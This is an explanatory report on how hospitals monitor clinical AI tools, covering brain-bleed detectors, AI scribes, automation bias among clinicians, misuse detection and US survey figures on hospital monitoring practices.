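A hospital that cannot look inside a device can compare the device's answers with those of other models. Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, built a monitor at Stanford that does this. They trained five models of different designs on 18,370 CT scans to detect brain bleeds, then ran them alongside an FDA-cleared device on 2,919 other scans. For each scan, the monitor reports how many of the five models agree with the device.

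| | Device right | Device wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five models agree with the device | 1,479 | 138 | 9% |
| At least one disagrees | 848 | 454 | 35% |

Disagreement was a useful warning, as it occurred on 454 of the device's 592 errors (77%). But a radiologist who rechecked every scan with any disagreement would recheck 1,302 scans, nearly half of the total, so Fang and colleagues set stricter thresholds for telling the radiologist to distrust the device.

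The value of these warnings depended on how common bleeds were. Among scans that the device had called positive, the gain in accuracy was much larger than the rate of false alarms. Among scans it had called negative, false alarms exceeded the gain when only 5% of patients had a bleed. The warnings could then improve accuracy by 0.41%, but 1.4% of cases were false alarms. These gains assume that the radiologist corrects every error after a warning, which the researchers did not test with radiologists at work.

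The method misses errors that all six models make together, as they did on 138 scans. Most of these scans contained a very faint bleed or something that closely resembled one. A scanner update could cause the same problem on more scans, because all six models would receive the altered images.

A later policy brief, *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026), reports that the monitor itself performed unevenly across gender, age and racial groups. The monitor also needs a large set of scans with known answers for every new use, although the benefit of more scans began to level off at around 10,000. Few hospitals could build such a monitor themselves. The researchers suggest that a hospital could also track agreement over weeks or months as a sign of drift, but their experiment tested single scans.

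### Taking the answers from radiologists' reports

Radiologists write a report on nearly every scan, so the correct answer is often already written down in ordinary prose, and language models can now extract it in bulk.

*Post-deployment Monitoring of AI Performance in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection by ChatGPT* (Rohren, Ahmadzade and colleagues, 2025) applied this to 332,809 head CTs from 37 American radiology practices. Aidoc's device had flagged 13,569 of them for a brain bleed. In a check of 200 cases, the language model almost always read the report correctly. The researchers also found that the odds of a false alarm were about seven times as high on Philips scanners, a comparison that a hospital with only one make of scanner could not have made.

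*A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (Flanders, Peng and colleagues, 2025) reports much weaker results from a similar test. Nine language models read the reports on 29,766 head CTs from 14 hospitals to check a device from Viz.ai. Two radiologists reviewed 1,726 of the reports and could not tell from 14% of them whether the patient had a new bleed. On the rest, the two best models had an AUROC of only 0.78, compared with 0.996 in the study by Rohren and colleagues.

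Much of the gap probably arises because Flanders and colleagues mainly reviewed hard cases, the scans on which the device and the language models disagreed. They also note that the 200 cases in the earlier study all came from scans that the device had flagged, so a hospital can learn little from that check about bleeds the device missed. Some errors came from the prompt, which did not exclude scalp bruises, and the models often counted these as bleeding inside the skull. Newer models would probably do better, but they still could not extract an answer that the radiologist did not write down.

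The choice of language model also changed the device's apparent performance. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the device scored 0.52 against one model's answers and 0.57 against the combined answers of all nine. A hospital that switches language models could mistake the resulting change in score for drift in the device, so it should first run the old and new models on the same past reports.

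The radiologists in the Viz.ai study could see the device's result before they wrote their reports. If the device misses a bleed and the radiologist, reassured by its result, misses it too, the report will agree with the device and the check will count the error as a success. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes a system in which staff review cases where the report and the AI disagree, then feed the corrected answers back into the monitoring. This fixes many wrong labels, but not those in cases where the report and the AI agree and are both wrong.

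### When a correct alert makes the model look wrong

Even a prompt and accurate record of outcomes can mislead once doctors act on a model's alerts. For example, a model might correctly give 200 patients a 50% risk of a complication. If doctors then prevent 40 of the 100 expected complications, the model's positive predictive value will appear to be 30% instead of 50%.

Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, point out that the opposite error happens among patients the model calls low-risk, whose results tend to look too good. This is possibly because doctors treat some of them on their own judgement, which hides the model's misses. A hospital that ignores both effects may get false alarms about a model that works and be late to notice one that is failing.

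Looking only at untreated patients' overall results reveals little about the model, because most of these patients are low-risk. In their 2022 paper, Feng and colleagues therefore compare untreated patients with others at the same predicted risk. In the example, 50 of the 200 high-risk patients received no treatment. If doctors chose whom to treat without regard to anything else that affects the risk, about 25 of those 50 should have the complication, in line with the model's prediction of 50%.

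Doctors usually have information that the model lacks. They may treat the sickest of the 200 patients, so that only 15 of the remaining 50 (30%) have the complication and the model appears to overestimate the risk. The comparison can still detect drift as long as doctors keep choosing whom to treat in the same way, because the figure will then stay near 30% from month to month unless something else changes.

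That condition may not last, because doctors' trust in a model changes with experience. Feng and colleagues cite TREWS, a sepsis warning system that led doctors to order antibiotics sooner. Doctors' earlier experience with its alerts affected how likely they were to use them. As doctors rely on a model more, its faults become harder to detect because fewer untreated patients remain for comparison. If doctors come to treat 190 of the 200 high-risk patients, only ten remain, and a fault will take far longer to show.

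Randomly assigning the extra care avoids the problem, because the high-risk patients who don't receive it are then a fair sample of all high-risk patients. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* warns that ethical and legal limits often rule this out. Withholding antibiotics from patients with suspected sepsis would be indefensible, but randomly assigning an extra follow-up appointment, the treatment in the 2023 paper by Feng and colleagues, might be acceptable if nobody knows whether the appointment helps.

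The same paper compares three standards a hospital could monitor. The first is the model's average predictive value, which is easy to understand but can hide a decline in one group. The second checks each group separately, which requires more data. The third and strictest checks for any kind of patient whose predicted risk is too extreme. It reacts fastest, but an alarm may concern very few people or a flaw the model had from the start.

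Treatment can also undermine retraining meant to correct drift. If a hospital retrains its model on records in which prompt treatment saved the sickest patients, the model may learn that such patients are at low risk. Subasri and colleagues list feedback loops among the risks of repeated retraining.

### Grading text

For tools that write text, the nearest thing to ground truth is a clinician's comparison of each text with its sources. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) describes this as a judgement of whether the output is "correct, complete, and safe". To check an AI scribe's note, the clinician would need the recording or transcript of the consultation.

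A hospital can't have clinicians check every note, so it has to review a sample. If one note in 100 contains a serious error, a review of 100 random notes has a 37% chance of finding none. The hospital would need to review about 300 notes to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. At five minutes each, that takes 25 hours of a clinician's time, and the review would only show that the error exists. Detecting a rise in the error rate from 1% to 2% would take many more notes.

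Language models can grade every note against criteria that clinicians have written, but the criteria limit what the models can find. In an example from *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, a doctor tells a patient to seek emergency care if the chest pain returns, and the scribe leaves this out of the note. If the criteria do not cover follow-up instructions, the grader may pass the note. A developer who then tunes the scribe to get higher grades has no reason to correct the omission.

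The FDA is paying for a large test of such graders. *FDA Awards Cognita Imaging $1.29M to Validate LLM-as-a-Jury Evaluation* (Pennic, 2026) describes an 18-month contract that began in June 2026. Cognita will have a panel of language models grade radiology reports written by humans and by AI, covering about a million examinations. Studies with human readers typically cover a few hundred, too few to include many rare diseases or unusual scanners. When the models disagree strongly, a radiologist will decide whether the report is wrong, the panel is wrong, or the case is ambiguous.

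A panel should cancel out some of the errors peculiar to a single model, as it did in the brain-bleed study, where most combinations of language models gave steadier results than one alone. But if radiologists review only the scans on which the models disagree, they won't see the errors that all the models miss. At Stanford, the five monitoring models and the device all agreed on the wrong answer for nearly 5% of scans.

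A hospital with an automated grader therefore still needs clinicians to review a random sample that includes texts the grader has passed. The sample can be fairly small if it is meant to check the grader. Staff could enter each disagreement between clinician and grader into a CUSUM, as they would a missed bleed, and rewrite the grader's criteria when the score crosses its threshold.

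## Can clinicians notice AI errors and misuse themselves?

Companies and hospitals often promise that a clinician will check every AI output before anyone acts on it. The clinician may well catch a single wrong output, but noticing that a tool has got worse overall requires comparing this year's errors with last year's, and a clinician sees one patient at a time.

### Experiments with deliberately wrong advice

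Researchers test whether clinicians catch AI errors by giving them some wrong AI advice and measuring how often they follow it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an early experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with help from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong, and even very experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of those 12 mammograms correctly.

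In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 American clinicians written cases of patients who were struggling to breathe. An AI scored how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease, and the clinicians decided whether to treat each one. When the AI was wrong, they made the right decision half the time, no better than chance. The cases were hard, though, and without AI the clinicians were right only 62% of the time.

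*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller experiment in which trainee radiologists read invented descriptions of breast scans, each with an AI estimate of the cancer risk. When the estimates were misleading, the rate at which the ten junior trainees recommended the right next step in the cancer cases fell from 92% to 48%. The ten senior trainees' performance barely changed. But the misleading estimates were off by at least 33 percentage points, so experienced readers may have found them easier to spot than typical AI errors.

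Training in AI did not stop incorrect AI advice from misleading doctors in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically, and they were free to ignore the advice. Half the doctors received advice with errors in three of the six cases, and they scored clearly lower than the rest.

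| Participants | Accuracy for comparison | Accuracy with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists reading mammograms: inexperienced | 80%, correct advice | 20% |
| The same experiment: moderately experienced | 81%, correct advice | 25% |
| The same experiment: very experienced | 82%, correct advice | 46% |
| US hospital clinicians (Jabbour and colleagues) | 62%, no AI | 50% |
| Junior trainee radiologists (Dusunceli Atman and colleagues) | 77%, correct advice | 45% |
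| Senior trainee radiologists in the same study | 91%, correct advice | 89% |
| AI-trained doctors in Pakistan | 85%, correct advice | 73%, errors in half the cases |

Experience usually helps. Among the American clinicians, physicians lost 10 percentage points, while physician assistants and nurse practitioners, who have shorter training, lost 18. The study was too small to test that difference properly.

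Most of these comparisons exaggerate the harm because they compare wrong advice with correct advice, so part of the drop in accuracy is just the loss of useful help. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* instead compared people's readings of X-rays before and after they saw the AI's opinion. Wrong opinions lowered accuracy by 4.8 points overall and by 9.6 points among students, but correct opinions raised it by 13.4 points. At those rates, the AI would help on balance unless it was wrong in nearly three-quarters of cases. Clinicians can therefore be more accurate with an AI and still be a poor safeguard against its errors, because their accuracy tends to fall if the AI gets worse.

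Clinicians might do better or worse than this at work. Participants in an experiment know that no patient will suffer, so they may be less careful. But they also see errors far more often than they would with a good commercial tool, which might make them more suspicious than a doctor who has seen the same software be right 200 times in a row.

Two obvious remedies, hiding predictions that are likely to be wrong and having the AI explain its reasoning, have had disappointing results. Jabbour and colleagues tried hiding predictions from half of their participants, who instead saw a message that the model "defers to you". Accuracy recovered only to 55%, and the clinicians failed to treat 42% of the conditions that needed treatment, compared with 31% when they had no AI. They may have read the missing prediction as a sign that the patient did not have the disease. The researchers also used the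 known diagnoses to decide what to hide, which no real tool could do. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that explanations do not reliably reduce over-reliance and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice.

### When clinicians do catch errors

Other studies are more encouraging. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI. The AI improved their estimates overall. Experts replaced a correct estimate with wrong AI advice at a rate of about 7%, close to the 6% to 11% in earlier studies from other specialties. Time pressure didn't make this more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger, because hurried experts relied more on the AI. Those with more professional experience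 relied on it less.

In *Evaluation of the performance of radiologists assisted by AI*, radiologists who used an AI to look for bowel cancer that had spread to the liver found more of the tumours without raising more false alarms. This suggests that they did not simply accept every mark the software made. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial of a chatbot that prepares patients' referrals, looked for signs that specialists were copying the chatbot's assessments. A classifier could not tell the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who did not, which is evidence against wholesale copying. It doesn't show that the doctors caught errors, since they might have ignored the chatbot.

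Whether clinicians catch AI errors seems to depend heavily on how much effort checking takes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people, not clinicians, checked AI suggestions in a labelling task and were less likely to correct a wrong one when the correction took extra work. A radiologist who doubts a mark on a scan can check the scan already on the screen, but a doctor who doubts an AI summary of a 300-page medical record has to open the record and search it. Clinicians are therefore likely to catch errors best when they are experienced, have formed an opinion first, have the evidence in view and are not in a hurry. But hospitals often buy AI to help less specialised staff or to save time.

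### Alerts and notes in daily use

Radiologists who read scans remotely for American hospitals and similar clients often work with software that flags brain bleeds. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, a survey of 65 such radiologists, only two said they trusted the AI when it conflicted with their first impression. This may reflect healthy independence, though people may well overstate their independence in a survey. The radiologists also had a low opinion of the alerts. Only 12 thought false alarms were rare enough to be acceptable, and 22 thought the time spent on them outweighed the system's benefits. Doctors who have learned to dismiss alerts are more likely to miss a correct one, even though they are less likely to follow a false one.

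Hospitals can record how often staff override an alert, but the rate is hard to interpret. At Michigan, only 12% of the patients flagged by Epic's first sepsis model went on to have sepsis. A nurse who dismissed every alert without looking would have been right 88% of the time, so a careful nurse and a careless one could have similar override rates. To tell them apart, the hospital has to check how many of the patients whose alerts they dismissed had sepsis.

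With AI scribes, a hospital can see more directly whether doctors catch errors, because it can compare the draft with the note the doctor signed. The University of California, Davis, tested a scribe with 31 doctors in the summer of 2024. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports that the doctors rated 356 of the drafts in detail. Something was missing from 18% of them, and 11.5% contained invented information. In 5.3%, an error could have caused serious harm if nobody had corrected it. One draft wrongly stated that the patient had diabetes, and another told a patient with ankle pain to start taking aspirin. If the 356 drafts were typical, the scribe produced about 400 notes with an error that serious during the two-month pilot.

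The company that supplied the scribe had editing figures for 960 notes, which show that doctors typically changed 9% of the words and signed 14.9% of the notes without changing anything. Many of the unchanged notes may have needed no changes, since about two-thirds of the rated drafts had no reported problem. The editing figures don't show whether doctors corrected the dangerous errors, because a doctor can change 9% of the words by tidying up the style. The error rates may be too low, because the doctors rated their own patients' drafts and could not report errors they had overlooked.

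Most edits seem to concern medical facts. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared 200 edited drafts with the final versions at another University of California hospital, in Irvine. Clinicians had changed 713 passages. Of these changes, 40% involved tests, procedures or orders, 27% medication, and only about 7% language style. In one example, a clinician replaced "one pump" of an epilepsy drug with a dose of 500 mg. All 200 notes had edits, so the study cannot show how many errors clinicians left in place.

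Doctors probably miss omissions more often than false statements. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in dentistry and other fields, reports that human review cut the share of significant errors in speech recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. But it also reports that omissions are especially hard to spot. In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, a trial of 248 AI notes, clinicians typically added 50 words to a note and deleted none. They evidently filled many gaps, though some additions may have been findings that nobody had said aloud for the scribe to record.

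### Why one clinician rarely sees a trend

Suppose ten radiologists share the work at a hospital that sees 20 brain bleeds a month. Their AI normally misses 5% of bleeds, but after a faulty update it misses 10%. Each radiologist sees about six bleeds over three months. Before the update, about seven of the ten would see no AI misses in that time. After it, only one would see more than one miss, and about five would still see none, so those five would have no reason to suspect that anything had changed.

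The radiologist who has seen two misses cannot conclude much either, because a tool that works normally will sometimes miss two of six bleeds. Pooling the department's cases would help, since the department as a whole would expect three misses in a normal quarter and six after the update. But chance alone would produce six or more misses in about one in twelve normal quarters, so the department would still need a CUSUM.

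This example assumes that the radiologists soon find out about every miss. In breast screening they would not, and a different hospital may diagnose the missed cancer. Clinicians also have nothing to compare the tool with. A radiologist who uses one AI does not know how its previous version would have read the same scan, or how often colleagues across the city disagree with their own AI tools.

Long experience with a tool can make changes in it harder to notice. Radiologists interviewed for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* said they learn where their AI tends to go wrong, recheck those findings carefully and move faster through the rest. This is a sensible way to catch familiar errors, but after an update the AI may make errors in the findings they have learned to trust.

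Clinicians notice changes that affect most of their patients at once, but someone has to count rare errors to detect a small rise in them. The Michigan nurses saw the surge in sepsis alerts within weeks, and a doctor would soon complain about an AI scribe that began to write every note in the wrong format.

### Finding misuse

Misuse can be easier to detect than drift, because the hospital often doesn't need to know the correct diagnosis. If a manufacturer tested a pneumonia tool only on adults, the hospital can match the tool's usage log with dates of birth to list every child on whom staff used it. This works only if the inventory records which patients the manufacturer tested the tool on. A clinician has to review the list, because some of the uses may have been reasonable.

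Clinicians can also misuse a tool by relying on its output too much. Some imaging tools are meant only to move urgent scans up the radiologist's list. Suppose 1,000 head scans include 50 with a bleed, and the tool flags 45 of them. If staff use the tool as intended, the other five patients wait longer, but a radiologist still reads their scans. But an emergency doctor who treats a missing flag as an all-clear may send those patients home with a bleed. The hospital could use the times in its records to find patients who left after the AI result but before the radiologist's report, and review those cases.

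Usage logs are most informative for tools built into the record system. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) used such logs to study 75 staff at a New York health system who could send patients replies drafted by AI. Staff used 19.4% of the drafts, so uncritical acceptance was not the norm. A hospital could use the same kind of logs to find a clinician who sends nearly every draft unchanged within seconds.

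Hospitals have far fewer records of public chatbot use. Network records may show that a staff computer connected to a chatbot's website, but usually not what the person asked or whether the answer affected a patient. If a doctor uses a personal phone on a mobile network, the hospital has no record. Anonymous surveys can give a rough idea of how common chatbot use is. Hospitals can also offer staff an approved chatbot and log its use.

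ECRI ranked the misuse of chatbots first among health technology hazards for 2026. ECRI's *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards* notes that general chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are not regulated as medical devices, yet clinicians and other staff increasingly use them. In one test, ECRI asked a chatbot whether staff could place a return electrode, the pad that carries current safely away from the body during electrical surgery, over a patient's shoulder blade. The chatbot wrongly said they could, and following its answer could have burned the patient. According to the Betsy Lehman Center's *AI chatbots top ECRI's list of health technology hazards for 2026*, ECRI excluded chatbots built for healthcare, so its tests don't cover them.

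AI has risen through ECRI's rankings. MedTech Dive reports that the 2024 list of health technology hazards included insufficient governance of AI, and ECRI's *Artificial intelligence tops 2025 health technology hazards list* ranked AI applications in general first a year later. The use of AI in diagnosis also came first in ECRI's separate list of patient safety concerns in 2026. ECRI chooses hazards using incident investigations, reporting databases and its own device tests, so the rankings reflect expert judgement about risk rather than a count of injured patients.

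ECRI advises hospitals to set up AI committees, train clinicians and audit their AI tools regularly. An audit of approved tools will not cover a chatbot that staff use without the hospital's knowledge, so training matters more for this kind of misuse than for most others.

### Better reports and better checks

In August 2026, ECRI extended its long-running problem reporting network to AI errors. It also published a survey of 124 people, most of them responsible for quality, safety, risk or compliance. Over the previous year, 31% had come across an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine percent said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The survey is too small and selective to show how common errors are, but the large unsure group suggests that reporting will miss some errors, because people can report only those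 they recognise.

Clinicians also have to find time to report problems. At Davis, the form for rating a draft note took a median of 38 seconds. The doctors had volunteered for the pilot and received regular reminders, but they completed only 356 of the roughly 620 ratings requested. Doctors who have not volunteered would probably complete fewer. A report button beside the AI output could reduce the work by automatically attaching the patient's record number, the output and the software version, so the doctor would only have to add what was wrong.

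Clinicians who report a problem should also hear what came of the report. ECRI investigates each report and tells the sender what it found, which is particularly useful to someone who was unsure whether the AI's output was wrong. There is little evidence yet on whether such replies lead to more reports about AI. Fear of blame also discourages reporting. 24x7 quotes a warning from ECRI's chief medical officer, Dheerendra Kommala, that hospitals can overlook early signs of risk when clinicians do not feel safe reporting them. A doctor who reports an AI error in a note may have to admit to having signed the note.

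None of this shows whether clinicians' routine checks work. Health Data Management reports that ECRI's Marcus Schabacker gave the example of a rule that a clinician must look at every X-ray the AI has interpreted. The clinician may only glance at each one, so Schabacker wants hospitals to define what the reviewer must check and audit how well the check works. Taylor and colleagues suggest tracking the share of AI notes that doctors leave unedited. A sudden rise could mean that the scribe has improved or that doctors have stopped reading the notes, and a clinician would have to review some of them to find out which.

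*Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, a 2026 review, recommends a more informative method, which is to record the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision. Suppose the AI is wrong in 100 cases, and radiologists had the right answer in 80 of them before they saw its result. If they end with the right answer in 70, the AI's errors led them to abandon ten correct diagnoses. The hospital should also count the cases in which a correct AI result led a radiologist to correct a wrong first opinion. This method requires knowing the correct diagnosis and having a radiologist commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. That takes time, so a hospital might do it for only a sample of scans.

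A hospital can get results sooner by planting wrong AI outputs among stored cases whose answers it knows. Airport security services test their staff similarly by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of real bags. The experiments with deliberately wrong advice show that this method can measure over-reliance, but not that regular testing reduces it. If a department's radiologists catch 40 of 50 planted errors, their true detection rate is probably between 67% and 89%. The test should use old cases outside the live record so that a planted error cannot affect a patient's treatment. The test is also worth repeating after a major update, when radiologists may no longer know the tool's usual mistakes.

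## How many hospitals monitor their AI, and who does the work?

Nearly all national figures on AI monitoring in American hospitals come from the information technology survey that the American Hospital Association sends to hospital chief executives each year. The chief information officer usually fills it in. Several research teams have analysed the answers, and their results seem to conflict because the teams counted different models and different hospitals.

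### What the surveys asked

Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota led the first analysis, which used the 2023 survey. The University of Minnesota School of Public Health reports that 2,425 acute-care hospitals answered and that about 65% used predictive models. MedTech Dive reports that 1,696 hospitals used them. Of these, 61% had used their own data to check the models' accuracy, and 44% had checked for bias, such as a higher rate of false alarms in one group of patients. Bielick and colleagues apply both percentages to all 2,425 hospitals, but more than 700 of those had not reported using any models.

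The 2024 survey, unlike the 2023 one, covered what hospitals did after they switched a model on. Hospitals reported whether they had evaluated all, most, some, few or none of their predictive models with local data for accuracy, for bias, and through "post-implementation evaluation or monitoring". They could also answer "don't know".

Of the hospitals that used predictive models, 79% monitored at least a few of them after introduction, but only 58% monitored most or all, according to survey results that ONC, the federal office for health information technology, published in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI* (2025). *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) gives the share that monitored most or all as 58.1%. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US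 Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) gives it as 53.3%, using the same survey.

| Analysis | Survey | Hospitals using models | Accuracy | Bias | Monitoring after introduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nong's study | 2023 | 1,696 | 61% | 44% | Not asked |
| ONC, at least a few models | 2024 | 1,587 | 82% | 74% | 79% |
| ONC, most or all models | 2024 | 1,587 | 71% | 57% | 58% |
| Everson and colleagues, most or all models | 2024 | 1,752 | 66% | 53% | 53% |

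The figures differ mostly because of their wording. A hospital that monitors one of its ten models counts towards the 79% but not the 58%. Nong's 61% for accuracy probably also refers to most or all models, because it is much closer to ONC's figure for most or all models that year (63%) than to its figure for at least a few (80%).

The remaining gap between 58% and 53% probably exists because the two analyses counted different hospitals. ONC counted hospitals whose models' results appear in the electronic health record or an app linked to it. Everson and colleagues also counted hospitals that use models only outside the record, which made up about a tenth of their total. The two figures would match if about one in eight of these extra hospitals monitored most of its models. Such a low rate is plausible, since Everson and colleagues think these hospitals have invested less in their models.

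The best estimate is that somewhat more than half of US hospitals with predictive models monitored most of them in 2024. A third of the hospitals in the analysis by Everson and colleagues did none of the three checks on most of their models.

### What a "yes" on the survey leaves open

A hospital that checked each model once, a month after introducing it, could truthfully give the same answer to the survey question as one that reviews every model monthly. The question also doesn't cover how often hospitals check, which measures they use or what result they would consider a problem. Nor does it cover whether monitoring has ever found a fault or led anyone to change or switch off a model, so the surveys cannot show how much monitoring protects patients.

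When asked about monitoring after introduction, 18% of respondents chose "don't know", although the survey went to the person who knew most about the hospital's information technology. Only about 3% said they monitored none of their models. Some of the hospitals that answered "don't know" may have had a clinical department monitoring the models without telling the IT office. But a chief information officer who doesn't know whether anyone is monitoring the models probably wouldn't hear about a problem in time.

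Answers from hospital chains can also overstate how much monitoring takes place. The question lets hospitals count evaluations that used data from the whole health system, so if a chain of 20 hospitals tests a model once at headquarters, all 20 could answer yes. This may be why for-profit hospitals, many of which belong to large chains, reported the highest rate of monitoring, at 81%. A central test can find faults in the model itself but could easily miss a broken laboratory feed at one hospital.

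About half of the hospitals did not answer the survey. To correct for size and location, the researchers gave more weight to answers from the kinds of hospital that responded least, such as small and rural ones. But hospitals that neglect their models may also be less willing to answer questions about them, and weighting cannot correct for that.

The figures are also ageing quickly. When hospitals answered the survey between April and September 2024, 31.5% had generative AI built into their record systems. A year later 61% did, according to *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026). The share was 77% when tools outside the record system were included, and 73% of hospitals used AI to draft notes from consultations. The paper reports what the tools do and who made them, but gives no figures on monitoring. The 2024 monitoring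 question covered only predictive models, so there is no comparable national figure for AI that drafts notes.

In 2025, 55% of hospitals used AI to help interpret medical images, but the published monitoring figures combine these tools with other AI. Fang and colleagues say that most radiology AI in use lacks robust performance monitoring.

### Small, rural and independent hospitals

Hospitals vary widely around the average. The table shows ONC's 2024 figures, and its two right-hand columns cover only hospitals that used predictive models.

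| Type of hospital | Use predictive models | Check accuracy of most or all | Monitor most or all after introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 beds or more | 96% | 74% | 65% |
| Fewer than 100 beds | 59% | 65% | 53% |
| Urban | 81% | 75% | 62% |
| Rural | 56% | 60% | 51% |
| Part of a health system | 86% | 76% | 62% |
| Independent | 37% | 41% | 38% |

Belonging to a health system seems to affect whether a hospital monitors its AI more than size or location does. The gap widened between 2023 and 2024, as the share of hospitals that checked the accuracy of most of their models rose from 66% to 76% among system hospitals and fell from 44% to 41% among independent ones. A small hospital in a system can use the system's data scientists, but an independent hospital has to hire its own or do without.

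However, independent hospitals are less likely to have models at all. Combining the table's percentages shows that about 33% of all system hospitals used predictive models without monitoring most of them, compared with about 23% of independent hospitals. Poor monitoring therefore extends beyond small hospitals with little money, although a model at an independent hospital is more likely to go unmonitored.

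According to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*, Nong's team suggested that hospitals skip these checks because of cost, a lack of technical skills or financial reward, and a belief that nobody requires the work. Some hospitals may also underestimate the harm a bad model could do.

Bielick and colleagues note that the hospitals least able to test a model often serve the patients most at risk from its errors. They want manufacturers to supply ready-made tools for local testing and governments to pay for shared facilities. They also ask whether hospitals that cannot evaluate AI safely should use it at all. Barring them would protect patients from bad models but also deny rural patients the good ones, so shared testing seems the better first step.

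### Relying on the company that sold the model

In 2024, 80% of hospitals with predictive models used some developed by their health record vendor. Among critical access hospitals, a federal category for small and remote hospitals, the share was 90%. These models are convenient because they already work with the hospital's data and screens. But hospitals that built their own models were more likely to test them locally than those that used the vendor's, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*.

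Hospitals that can build a model already employ people who can test one, but hospitals that buy their models may have only the vendor's accuracy figures. Those figures can be misleading, as Epic's were for its first sepsis model.

A vendor could in principle be very good at monitoring, because it has customers in hundreds of hospitals and could spot a fault that would take any one hospital years to find. But the survey did not cover whether vendors monitor their models after installation or tell hospitals what they find. Everson and colleagues conclude that, because so many hospitals lack complete monitoring of their own, it is more important that vendors make sure their products are safe.

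Among customers of the largest health record vendor, 63% of hospitals monitored most of their models, compared with 49% of other hospitals. The vendor may make monitoring easier, or its customers may be larger and richer. ONC's figures cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### Who is accountable

The 2024 survey also asked who was accountable for evaluating the models, and hospitals could name more than one group. A committee for predictive AI was the most common answer (66%), followed by department leaders (60%), a committee for clinical decision support (56%) and a senior executive (55%). IT staff came last, at 41%. Only 3% of hospitals said none of these was accountable.

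Three-quarters of hospitals named several groups as accountable, and a quarter named four. ONC compares this with banking, where front-line staff, risk managers and internal auditors each check financial models. The comparison is generous, because those three groups have different jobs and the survey does not show whether the hospitals' groups do. If a committee, an executive and a department head are all accountable for the same sepsis model, each may assume that another is checking the figures. The survey also did not ask who collects those figures, which a committee needs before it can review them.

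The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI), an American non-profit, brought together leaders from several health organisations to discuss these problems. IHI's *AI Monitoring* describes how some organisations assign three named people to each model: a clinician who knows how staff use it, a data scientist who can interpret its results and an IT specialist who keeps it running. IHI says most organisations still rely on manual audits and occasional reviews because no ready-made system tracks performance continuously, separates results by patient group and detects drift as it happens.

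The group's example shows why the clinician and the data scientist need each other. A hospital's model for predicting which heart failure patients would be readmitted had an AUROC above the usual standard. When the oversight committee asked how often the model's high-risk flags were right, it found that most were wrong. The model ranked patients reasonably well, but nurses who followed up its alerts would soon have learned to ignore them.

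### How Stanford monitors its tools

Stanford Health Care in California has one of the best-described monitoring programmes. In the framework that Keyes and colleagues developed there, each tool has a monitoring plan that names the measures, the review dates, the people who must act if a measure changes, and what they should do. The plans cover whether the system is running properly, whether its output is accurate, and whether it still benefits patients or staff.

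OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a commercial summary of the Stanford paper, reports that Stanford has written plans for 12 tools and divides the work as follows.

| What Stanford monitors | Typical measures | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| System integrity | Uptime, delays, errors, data feeds | Data and software engineers |
| Performance | Accuracy, positive predictive value, drift | Data scientists and informatics specialists |
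| Impact | Whether staff use the tool and act on it, user feedback | Business analysts and the tool's owner in the organisation |

Stanford reviews its AI tools monthly, quarterly or yearly, and may retrain a tool, change its settings or retire it as a result. For generative tools, staff look at user feedback, results on test cases and breaches of the limits on what the tool may do.

The summary also mentions an acceptance band of 75% to 125% for decisions about retraining or retiring a tool. It does not explain the band, but it probably means that Stanford considers action when a measure falls below three-quarters of its expected value or rises more than a quarter above it. An upper limit makes sense for the number of patients flagged, for example, because a sudden rise can be as worrying as a fall. For sensitivity, though, the band would be very loose. A tool that should catch 90% of cases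 could drop to 68% and stay within the band, missing 32 of every 100 cases instead of 10. A hospital that copies the idea should set a separate limit for each measure, based on how much harm an error does.

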